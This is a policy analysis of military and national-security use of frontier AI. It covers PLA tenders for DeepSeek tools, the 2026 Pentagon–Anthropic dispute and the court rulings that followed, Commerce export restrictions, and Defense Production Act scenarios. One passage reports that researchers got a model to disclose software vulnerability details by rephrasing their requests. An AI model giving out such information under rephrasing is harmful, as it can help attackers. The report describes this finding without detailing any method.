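Someone still has to install the software and supply the computers, so contractors' sales can be measured. Jamestown found that private companies had won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the PLA. One of them, Shanxi 100 Trust, has defence contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of renminbi, or at least a few million dollars. These sums measure what the military spends on running AI, but not the share spent on a particular model.

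Chip purchases also help show military use of AI models, because even free software needs hardware. The May 2025 request for 16 H100s named a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that model takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen H100s are enough for a research group to run several copies, but far too few to train a frontier model. CSET has found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026.

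The most useful measure for tracking change is the share of AI-related tenders that name a given model. An analyst would have to collect the tender notices every month, save copies before they disappear, and count a request and its later award as one project. The share would measure demand rather than use, and the method would fail if the PLA stopped publishing the notices or naming the models.

### Allegations and denials

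US officials have made claims about Chinese AI companies that go beyond what the public tenders show.

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| The PLA has sought tools that run on DeepSeek and Qwen | Documented in tenders |
| Contractors have won PLA work to build DeepSeek tools | Documented in procurement records |
| The PLA has used DeepSeek in a live operation | The House committees identified no case |
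| DeepSeek willingly helps China's military | Alleged by the State Department, not shown by the tenders |
| Alibaba is a Chinese military company | Alleged by the Pentagon, denied by Alibaba |
| Zhipu has a channel to a military cyber unit | Alleged by the House committees with "moderate confidence" |

The State Department told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. A tender for a tool that uses DeepSeek's models doesn't prove this, because a contractor can build the tool without the company's help. DeepSeek and China's defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions, and Alibaba did not comment on military use of Qwen.

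On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, which now has 188 entries (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). Alibaba sued later that month. It told Global Times that it is not a military company and has no part in "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for defence (Global Times, 2026, *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*). In July a judge ruled that the Pentagon had to give Alibaba a reprieve (Dent, 2026, *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban*). The tenders do not contradict Alibaba's denial, since the PLA can use Qwen without buying anything from Alibaba.

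The claim about Zhipu is based on visits rather than purchases. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. According to IANS, the report doesn't say what they discussed. Both committee chairmen are Republicans who want wider federal restrictions on Chinese models.

In October the US Department of Homeland Security ordered 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove any they had. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, objected, accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Her criticism does not establish whether the PLA uses DeepSeek.

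### Comparing China with the United States

There is no Chinese equivalent of OpenAI's documented 0.011% or Anthropic's court figures. No public record shows what the PLA pays DeepSeek or Alibaba for their models, and it could be paying nothing even if soldiers use them heavily. The PLA also publishes no user count like the Pentagon's for GenAI.mil.

Comparing spending totals is misleading. The 2,090 Chinese award notices with prices add up to $535.5 million, or about $268 million a year. If the notices without prices were of average size, the Chinese total would be about $366 million a year. US agencies obligated about $2.8 billion a year in the latest Brookings count, about ten times the priced Chinese total. The two counts also cover different years and define AI differently, and a dollar buys more engineering work in China. Both leave out classified contracts, which may be a larger part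 of the total in one country than in the other. In an earlier study, CSET judged the PLA's investment in AI to be roughly equal to the US military's.

The available dates also don't show which military adopts commercial models faster. A PLA unit asked for DeepSeek in March 2025, about two months after R1 came out, while the Pentagon took 203 days to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil as a working service. The Chinese notice records only a request, and doesn't show when the system was ready or whether anyone finished it.

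The requests are more comparable. An analyst could search both countries' public tenders from the same months for named language models, then compare the tasks the models are meant to do and the share of AI tenders that name them. Both militaries want help with documents, software and cyber operations, and both rely on contractors to fit commercial models into their systems.

Reuters also reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). If the researchers paid for access as ordinary customers, the labs would have recorded the money as commercial revenue, and their financial accounts would not reveal the military use.

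## How fast two US government interventions took effect in 2026

National security accounts for only a small share of frontier AI work, so it matters how quickly that share could grow. Two disputes between the US government and Anthropic in 2026 provide some evidence. In the first, the Pentagon took more than six months to move its classified work from Claude to other models. In the second, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone within days.

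### The demand for "all lawful purposes"

The Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic agreed, with two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which can attack without human intervention. The two sides had been negotiating for months when the dispute became public in mid-February.

A senior official told Axios that the boundaries of the two exceptions were unclear, and that the military couldn't negotiate each use with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought this argument had some merit. He said nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions (quoted in Kahn, *In its fight with the Pentagon*, 2026). But he also argued that Congress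 should set the rules, instead of leaving them to a defence secretary and a chief executive.

Anthropic made an exception for lethal autonomous warfare because it had never tested Claude for that use and did not trust it to work reliably. It made the surveillance exception because it was concerned that the law is out of date. The Pentagon can already collect social media posts and gun permits, as Axios noted, and AI could make such scattered records far more useful for watching civilians.

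Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and held to a deadline of Friday 27 February. He threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, label the company a supply chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply a version of Claude without restrictions. The Act is a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the position "incoherent" because the supply chain label treated Claude as a danger, while using the Act treated it as essential.

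Trump announced the federal ban on using Anthropic about an hour before the deadline, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label shortly after it, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider. The Pentagon made the label formal on 5 March. It did not use the Defense Production Act.

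### Moving classified work off Claude

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump bans Claude and Hegseth announces the designation | 0 |
| 5 March | The designation becomes formal | 6 |
| 17 March | The Pentagon's AI chief says the move is more than a month from starting | 18 |
| 1 May | The Pentagon announces classified-network agreements with other companies | 63 |
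| 15 June | The Pentagon says it has moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows | 108 |
| 10 September | A Pentagon official says about 90% of classified work has moved | 195 |
| 30 September | Target for finishing | 215 |
| 13 October | News reports quote Palantir's technology chief saying the Pentagon has replaced Claude | 228 |

The government quickly cut its contractual ties with Anthropic. By the time Anthropic sued on 9 March, GSA had ended the deal that offered Claude to agencies for $1, and the Treasury had said it was cutting ties. The government also found another supplier within hours of the ban, when OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks, according to Scientific American. OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash. The Pentagon accepted those limits, which weakens its claim that it could not work with a supplier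 that set any, although OpenAI's limits may be looser than the ones Anthropic wanted.

*Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites reports that the military still used Claude in operations against Iran after Trump's order. In mid-March, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving those operations to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

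To replace a model, staff have to get the new one approved for the network, connect it to the same data, rewrite instructions tuned for the old one, and check that the results are still good enough. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that military developers had built agents on Claude to sift through large amounts of data, and that switching meant losing them.

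Some of the delay was deliberate. The chief information officer of one federal agency told Air Force Times that the agency would drag out the change, hoping for a settlement before the six months ran out. The Pentagon had told contractors to report their reliance on Anthropic and start winding it down, and they were considering whether to keep a way to return to Claude quickly.

The Pentagon's pace seems to have slowed over the summer. It moved two-thirds of its workflows in the first 108 days, or about 0.6 percentage points a day. If the September figure measures the same thing, it moved another 23 points in the next 87 days, or less than 0.3 points a day. Perhaps the hardest systems came last. But the June figure covered "AI workflows" and the September one covered classified work, so the slowdown may come partly from a change in what officials counted. The June figure may also have been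 too high. A week earlier, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) said the department was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems.

The September figure comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". That probably means by early July, in which case moving Maven, one of the military's most heavily used AI systems, took at most about four and a half months. Michael also said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. He had an interest in presenting the change as a success.

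If the six-month limit ran from Hegseth's post, it expired on 27 August and the Pentagon missed it, because about a tenth of the classified work was still on Claude two weeks later. But the department may have been working to a later date. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, and that was before the Pentagon's own deadline, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

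The Pentagon had probably finished replacing Anthropic's AI by mid-October. In *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Stan (2026) quotes Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, as saying "It's already been replaced" and reports his claim that operations weren't affected. Sankar knows Maven well, but Maven had switched months earlier, and his account is less reliable for systems that Palantir doesn't run.

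Moving 90% of the classified work took 195 days. ChatGPT arrived on GenAI.mil 203 days after OpenAI announced that it was coming. The two projects involved different networks and security levels, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but both suggest that the Pentagon needs about half a year to put a new commercial model into wide use.

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts. It argued in the federal district court in San Francisco that one designation violated the defence procurement law the Pentagon had cited for it. It challenged the other, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

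In San Francisco, the government argued that Anthropic had destroyed the military's trust by trying to dictate policy and might sabotage its software in future. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Pentagon could examine every model before using it, and that the company could not switch off or change a deployed model, or see what the military did with it. Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March but delayed her order's effect for a week so the government could appeal. She wrote that if the chain of command was the concern, the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026).

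Lin made her decision final on 27 August. She accepted that the military should have wide freedom to choose its suppliers, but ruled that its actions against Anthropic were "unlawful retaliation" for speech, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). She ordered the Pentagon to remove the designation.

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one. The majority found it reasonable to designate a company that refused to let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

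Anthropic's argument about remote control does not fully answer Katsas. A model trained to refuse certain requests could refuse one during an operation without anyone at Anthropic intervening. But the Pentagon could reduce that risk by testing the model first or buying a different one, without labelling the company a security threat.

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. Anthropic remains excluded because the Pentagon needs only one valid designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted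 that it would probably agree to rehear it. He based this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

None of these rulings visibly changed how fast the department replaced Claude. The department continued the replacement after losing in March. A week after it lost again in August, a senior official reaffirmed the blacklist (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The designation under the other law was still in force, and no court had ordered the Pentagon to buy Claude.

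The appeals court's ruling could matter more for the speed of future interventions because, if it stands, a defence secretary may be able to exclude a supplier before hearing its side. Morse explains that the court approved an immediate exclusion on urgent national-security grounds. Anthropic argues that the secretary did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

### The June export restrictions

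Anthropic announced on Friday 12 June that it was taking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) gives the fullest account of the following days.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an order on voluntary testing that does not authorise mandatory licences for new models |
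| By 12 June | Amazon researchers reportedly get Fable 5 to reveal information about software vulnerabilities and tell the White House |
| 12 June | Anthropic announces that it is taking both models offline |
| 13–14 June | Anthropic sends senior technical staff to Washington, and dozens of security executives sign a letter of protest |
| 16 June | The dispute is still unresolved |
| By August | Both models are back on sale |

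Roytburg does not name the legal authority behind the restrictions. The Commerce Department's general power over exports of civilian technology comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the department's regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. A ban on foreign nationals fits this "deemed export" rule. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule, as it did in August 2022 for some of Nvidia's AI chips. Such a letter would explain why the restrictions arrived so suddenly, but this is an inference from the department's usual powers. It is also unclear what the department considered an export, since customers exchange text with Claude but never receive the model.

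The ban applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic turned the models off for Americans too, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. A lab may know a customer's billing address but not the nationality of every employee who shares the account.

The government was concerned that Fable 5 would reveal software vulnerabilities if a user rephrased the question. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, who signed the letter, said that companies use the same models to find holes in their own code, so a shutdown hurts defenders too. He said the normal remedy was to tell the developer and let it fix the problem. These are good arguments against the restrictions if the vulnerabilities were as minor as Anthropic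 said, but the government didn't publish its assessment.

Amazon's role is also open to suspicion. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic but sells competing models. Some reports suggest that its researchers told Anthropic about the problem before going to the White House.

It is less clear how the restrictions ended than how they began. The government worked with Anthropic on both models after the shutdown, according to Forlini's account of the White House's testing framework, and the models then returned to sale. The shutdown lasted at least four days and probably no more than about two months. How fast it began is more useful to measure than how long it lasted. The restrictions took two models away from customers around the world within days, and perhaps within hours.

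### Why one change took months and the other took days

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 centrally because it controlled access to them. It could not do the same for Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, if its lawyer's description is right. Hegseth's announcement changed Anthropic's legal status at once, but the copies of Claude already on those networks kept working until military staff replaced them.

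The two interventions also had different aims. The June restrictions only had to stop people using the models, and nobody had to provide a substitute. The Pentagon needed the new models to do the same jobs as Claude during a war. Supplying a model to classified users therefore takes much longer than taking one away from customers, which can be almost immediate.

Neither intervention shows a large rise in the share of frontier AI work done for national security. The Pentagon mostly moved existing work from one lab to others. For example, if Anthropic and OpenAI were the same size, and military work made up 1% of the use of Anthropic's models and none of OpenAI's, moving all of it to OpenAI would reverse those figures but leave the combined share at 0.5%.

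A rise from 1% to 10% would require more than replacement, because the military would also need extra chips in secure buildings, more cleared engineers and enough useful work for the models, so half a year is probably too short an estimate. But some officials stalled in 2026, and the Pentagon had few alternatives ready because it had relied on Claude alone for classified work. It now has several approved suppliers, and Maven's quicker move suggests that important systems can go first.

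Approval also doesn't guarantee heavy use. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home, partly because users couldn't connect GenAI.mil's models to other software. If many staff have the same experience, the military could add models quickly without generating many more tokens.

The June restrictions did not increase the share either. They affected two of the 12 or more models that Anthropic released to the public in 2025 and 2026 (at most 17%), but neither model became government-only, and the Commerce Department isn't a defence or intelligence agency.

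A similar order could raise the military's share of a lab's work very quickly by reducing the lab's other work, even if the military used no more AI than before. If a lab does 1% of its work for the military and an order stops half of the rest, the military's share almost doubles, to about 2%. If the order stops all of the rest, the share becomes 100%.

A Defense Production Act order would have been a better test of how fast defence work could grow, because it would have forced a lab to do new work for the military. Hegseth's threat in February gave Anthropic three days to decide, but no one has measured how long the company would have needed to produce the version he wanted.

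## How large the shares could become in a crisis

Neither of the 2026 disputes raised the military's share of frontier AI work much, and no government has yet tried to raise it quickly. Two historical precedents point in opposite directions. Defence grew from under 2% of the American economy in 1940 to more than a third in 1943. Two decades later, the US government's share of integrated-circuit sales fell from nearly all to 37% in six years, even though the government spent more on circuits every year.

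### The turn to war production, 1940–44

The spending figures in the table come from *The Budget for Fiscal Year 1992*, which lists federal spending back to 1940.

| Fiscal year | Defence spending | Multiple of previous year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | $1.7 billion | | 1.7% |
| 1941 | $6.4 billion | 3.9 | 5.6% |
| 1942 | $25.7 billion | 4.0 | 17.8% |
| 1943 | $66.7 billion | 2.6 | 37.0% |
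| 1944 | $79.1 billion | 1.2 | 37.9% |

Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so Pearl Harbor, in December 1941, fell in the middle of fiscal 1942. Defence spending had already almost quadrupled in fiscal 1941, while the country was still at peace. Other measures of the peak differ somewhat. The economic historian Tassava, adjusting for inflation, puts defence at 32% of GDP in 1943, while the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) puts it above 40%.

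Factories took longer to convert to war production than these totals suggest. Car makers resisted military work because they feared losing customers to competitors that kept making cars. They converted fully only in 1942 and contributed little to aircraft production until 1943, according to Tassava. Aircraft makers also needed new buildings. Their floor space grew from 13 million square feet before the war to more than 167 million in 1943, according to *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9*. The US government took almost four years, from August 1939 to May 1943, to settle on its final set of mobilisation agencies, and *Industrial Mobilization* says this is partly why output was lower than it could have been.

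Even in a total war, the military could not take all of the economy's output. In late 1942 Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, persuaded the armed services to cut their demands for the following year, arguing that an all-out effort would damage the economy's ability to keep producing for the war. A government that took over most of a lab's capacity would have a similar problem, because hospitals, power companies and weapons makers also use its models.

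A lab could switch to military work much faster than a car factory could. Car factories needed new machine tools before they could make aircraft parts, but a lab's chips can start serving military users immediately, as long as the military's data is allowed in the building that houses them.

The share would be harder to raise, though, because the labs are growing fast. Between 1940 and 1944 the American economy roughly doubled in money terms, so most of the growth in military spending raised its share of the economy. By contrast, OpenAI's annualised revenue grew fivefold in 17 months. The wartime economy could also draw on idle workers, with more than 8 million people unemployed in 1940. Labs have no comparable reserve of idle chips, so sudden military demand would mostly displace other customers.

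### Integrated circuits, 1962–68

An integrated circuit puts many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed the first ones in 1958 and 1959, but private customers were sceptical. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against using them in its new computers. The government created the market in 1962, when NASA chose integrated circuits for the Apollo guidance computer and the Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II missile. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) reproduces the sales figures.

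| Year | Total sales | Sales to the federal government | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

The government figures for the first three years are estimates. They cover all federal buyers, including NASA and the aviation regulator, so the military's share was lower.

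The government was the first customer for integrated circuits, whereas frontier AI labs had a huge civilian business before the Pentagon signed its 2025 agreements. The semiconductor industry of the 1970s is a closer match. According to Slomovic, the government's share of all semiconductor sales peaked at 48% in 1960 and fell to 6% by 1973. It then doubled to 12% in four years, which shows that the share can recover after civilian customers have taken over a market. The expansion of the Vietnam War was not enough to raise the share, which slipped from 28% in 1965 to 25% in 1968 even though government purchases of semiconductors rose by 19%.

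Prices also distort the comparison. In the mid-to-late 1950s, the military paid about twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers, so its share of revenue overstated its share of devices. With AI, the labs' $1 offers and free services have the opposite effect.

Another obstacle is that companies may choose not to take part. In 1979 the Pentagon began a programme to develop very fast chips for weapons, and Intel and AMD stayed out, partly because they feared security rules would stop them from selling the results commercially. An AI lab with a fast-growing civilian business could make the same choice, at least while participation is voluntary.

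### The growth formula

Both precedents fit a simple formula:

share after t years = starting share × (yearly growth factor of government demand / yearly growth factor of lab revenue)^t

Government purchases of integrated circuits grew by a factor of 1.75 a year, while total sales grew by a factor of 2.07. The government's share of sales therefore shrank by about 15% a year and reached 37% after six years.

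Suppose a lab gets 0.5% of its revenue from national security, and each year government demand grows tenfold while the lab's total revenue triples. The national security share would be 1.7% after one year, 5.6% after two and 10% after about two and a half. The next table shows the share after two years for other growth rates, again starting from 0.5%.

| Yearly growth of government demand | Lab revenue grows 1.5 times a year | Lab revenue triples each year |
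|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Quadruples, as defence spending did in 1941 and 1942 | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Grows tenfold | 22% | 5.6% |

If a lab's revenue triples every year, government demand could grow as fast as American defence spending did at the start of the Second World War and still provide less than 1% of revenue after two years. The share would rise much faster if the lab's commercial growth stalled.

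The formula breaks down once the government becomes a large customer, because its own payments then push up the lab's revenue. After five years, the tenfold example gives a share of more than 200%. A safer version projects commercial revenue separately:

share = government revenue / (government revenue + commercial revenue)

If commercial revenue triples each year, the share is 5.3% after two years and 67% after five. If commercial revenue grows by half each year, the two-year share is 18% rather than 22%.

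Converting the shares into dollars shows which growth rates are believable. OpenAI's revenue is currently $50 billion a year, so a 0.5% share is $250 million. If that grew tenfold each year for two years, it would reach $25 billion. A 10% share of today's revenue would be $5 billion a year, which is almost twice the $2.8 billion a year that US agencies obligated to all AI contracts in the latest Brookings count, and two and a half times the Energy Department's AI request for 2027. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for fiscal 2026, but most of that was for drones and other vehicles.

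The sum looks much smaller next to weapons spending. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes about $30.4 billion under the Defense Production Act, of which $5.6 billion is for missile and munitions production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). None of this money is specifically for AI. Congress may not approve the full $30.4 billion, which is more than twice the roughly $13.1 billion it has provided for the Act's programmes since 2020. $5 billion would be about 0.5% of the whole defence budget, which is about $1 trillion a year.

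### What limits each measure

**AI companies can't earn more from the government than Congress has funded.** A temporary funding law holds most programmes at 2026 levels until 11 December. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* notes that the law also stops the Pentagon from starting production of new items or speeding up existing production. The Pentagon could more easily buy extra software licences under an existing programme than a new AI system.

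Congress can act quickly in an emergency. It approved $40 billion three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Pentagon can also move several billion dollars a year between its own accounts, though the purposes are limited and congressional committees have some oversight. So money could be available within 30 days, though the lab's revenue might rise more slowly.

**The supply of approved data centres limits compute.** GenAI.mil was already short of capacity in September. Chips can't be used for secret work until they are in a building and on a network approved for it. xAI set up its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days, using an existing factory. That is probably close to the fastest possible time for a large site, and a classified one would also need guards, cleared builders and a security inspection. Amazon's planned data centres for government customers could remove this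 limit within a few years.

**Clearances limit how many staff can do classified work.** A top-secret clearance for a contractor's employee took roughly eight months in 2024 and 2025. A secret clearance took less time, and some applicants can start earlier on an interim clearance. A lab with 5,000 employees would need 500 cleared people to put 10% of its staff on classified work. It could hire some from Palantir, Amazon or the military, but few of them would know how to train a frontier model. Many of the researchers who do are foreign, and normally only US citizens can hold a clearance.

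Officials can shorten the clearance process if they accept more risk. In July 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered a clearance for Robert Oppenheimer despite the security service's doubts about him. A lab can also put uncleared staff on unclassified military work straight away.

**Testing and approval limit how quickly new versions can be used.** A lab can tune a government copy of a model in days, but the military can't use it until officials have approved it for the right network. The Pentagon took about 200 days to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, and about as long to move most of its classified work off Claude. Its January 2026 AI strategy set a target of having new models in use within 30 days of their public release. That seems possible for an upgrade from a supplier already on the network, but a new supplier or a model with very different abilities would probably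 take longer.

### How a priority order could redirect computing capacity

Buying more is slow when other customers already hold the chips. The Defense Production Act lets the government go to the front of the queue. The steps for a priority order are fairly routine:

1. The Pentagon places an order for computing or model use with a lab or cloud company and marks it as "rated".
2. The company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject the order, or 10 if it has the highest rating.
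3. If the company accepts, it must serve the government before customers with unrated orders whenever it can't meet the deadline otherwise.
4. It passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so that the chips or electrical equipment for the order also come first.

The Pentagon places about 300,000 rated orders a year under the Defense Production Act, mostly for ordinary military supplies. Its lawyers would have little trouble extending the practice to cloud computing. In 2003, Congress widened the Act's definition of national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, such as computer systems. The Act also shields companies from damages if carrying out a rated order makes them break a commercial contract.

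Suppose a lab has 5 million H100-equivalents and accepts a rated order for 250,000 of them for three months. The national-security share of its compute would rise by 5 percentage points during those months and by 1.25 points averaged over the year. The lab's other customers would get slower answers, or the lab would delay a training run.

The order could also go to the lab's cloud provider. If the Pentagon placed a rated order with Microsoft for chips that OpenAI rents, it might take computing capacity from OpenAI. Government use of AI chips would rise, but OpenAI's national-security share would rise only if the Pentagon ran OpenAI's models on those chips.

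The Trump administration has already been using the Act more widely. In March 2026 it gave the Energy Department power to direct contracts for energy needs (Federation of American Scientists, *Trump's DPA Play*). In June it used the Act to rebuild weapons stocks after the war with Iran (The National, *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies*, 2026). The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), an internal order from August, sets up a process for passing priority ratings to the contractors that run its laboratories. A laboratory could presumably use such a rating to get parts for an AI supercomputer ahead of a commercial buyer.

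### Where lawyers disagree

Legal analysts had identified the Act as a likely tool well before the dispute with Anthropic. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) placed it among the most promising existing powers over frontier AI, and CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* concluded that the Act's application to AI "can be substantial". The disagreement is over what the government can demand under it.

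The fullest analysis is *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written during Hegseth's ultimatum. Rozenshtein considers it well established that the government can demand priority access to an existing product, including software. Under the same section of the Act, the president can also make a company accept a contract and can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he chooses. The government used this allocation power to ration metals during the Korean War but has rarely used it since, so courts have said little about its limits.

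One dispute is over whether a company must supply something it doesn't already make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, found that some federal agencies think it must, but he argues that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The regulations partly support him, because a company may reject a rated order for an item it doesn't supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

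This makes the definition of the product crucial. If the Pentagon demanded Claude without Anthropic's usage restrictions, it could argue that it was buying the same model on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it offers no such service to anyone. Rozenshtein cites Charlie Bullock, the 2024 memo's lead author, who observed that neither argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

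An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), three lawyers at Jones Walker, describe Hegseth's threat as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety architecture. The government could reply that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Such an order might also raise a free-speech question if courts regard a lab's choices about how its model behaves as expression.

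A claim on computing capacity avoids most of these problems. Labs and cloud companies already sell computing, and the government would be asking for the same thing sooner. The government might still have to show a shortage. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. That case would be stronger for AI chips than for any one model, since the Pentagon now has several approved model suppliers.

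A lab that objected would probably obey the order, because refusal can be a crime, while asking a judge to suspend it. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes do this within days. Legal experts in the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* also expected challenges. But the government may not need to win in court, or even issue an order, if the threat of one makes a company agree to sell.

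The Act may soon change or lapse. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved that date to 11 December, and ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* confirms that the temporary funding measure included the extension. If Congress lets the powers lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts. However, Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a law firm's analysis of an earlier lapse, argues that agencies could still place rated orders under some existing contracts.

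A House bill would renew the Act for five years but allow priority orders only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The committee in charge approved it 41 to 0 in April. The restriction would matter most before a crisis, since a president could declare an emergency once the crisis began.

### Estimates for 30 days, six months and two years

The estimates below are for one lab with annualised revenue of $50 billion and 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly the size of OpenAI if its compute tripled in 2026. In the first two cases, its commercial revenue and total compute triple each year at the low end of the range and grow by half each year at the high end. The other assumptions are:

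- **More purchases:** National security starts at 0.5% of revenue. Government demand doubles each year at the low end. At the high end it grows tenfold each year until it reaches $10 billion a year, or 1% of the defence budget.
- **Priority claims on compute:** The government claims enough capacity for military staff to run AI agents for hours a day. Between 5,000 and 50,000 people do so after 30 days, between 20,000 and 200,000 after six months, and between 100,000 and 1 million after two years. Each needs 1.16 H100-equivalents, the rate used earlier for heavy use of agents.
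- **Government direction of a whole lab:** Half the lab's compute serves customers and half goes to research and training. The government redirects 5–20% of the research half within 30 days, 20–75% within six months and 40–100% within two years. It takes none of the customers' half in the first 30 days, up to 10% by six months and up to 50% by two years.

| Case | Measure | 30 days | Six months | Two years |
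|---|---|---|---|---|
| More purchases | Revenue | 0.5–0.6% | 0.4–1.3% | 0.2–8% |
| Priority claims | Compute | 0.1–1% | 0.3–4% | 0.3–10% |
| Direction of a whole lab | Compute | 2.5–10% | 10–43% | 20–75% |

The growth rates and user numbers are judgements, so the ranges show what follows from the assumptions rather than how likely each outcome is. In the purchases case, the share could fall during a crisis if the lab's other business grew faster than government demand. Without the $10 billion limit, the high figure after two years would be 18%.

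The range for priority claims depends mostly on what military staff do with AI. If 2 million of them used it only for chat, at the world's average rate, they would need about 1,200 H100-equivalents, or 0.02% of the lab's compute today. A claim for a large training run could go well above the table's range for a few months, but the government would need a model worth training and people to train it. Secret work would start more slowly than the 30-day figures imply, because the lab's ordinary data centres aren't approved for it.

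For whole-lab direction, the table counts only compute that the government has moved to its own purposes. Counting everything under government control as national-security work would make the share 100% on the first day, even if the lab kept serving students and software companies exactly as before. Research compute moves first because the lab can pause an experiment without cutting off a paying customer.

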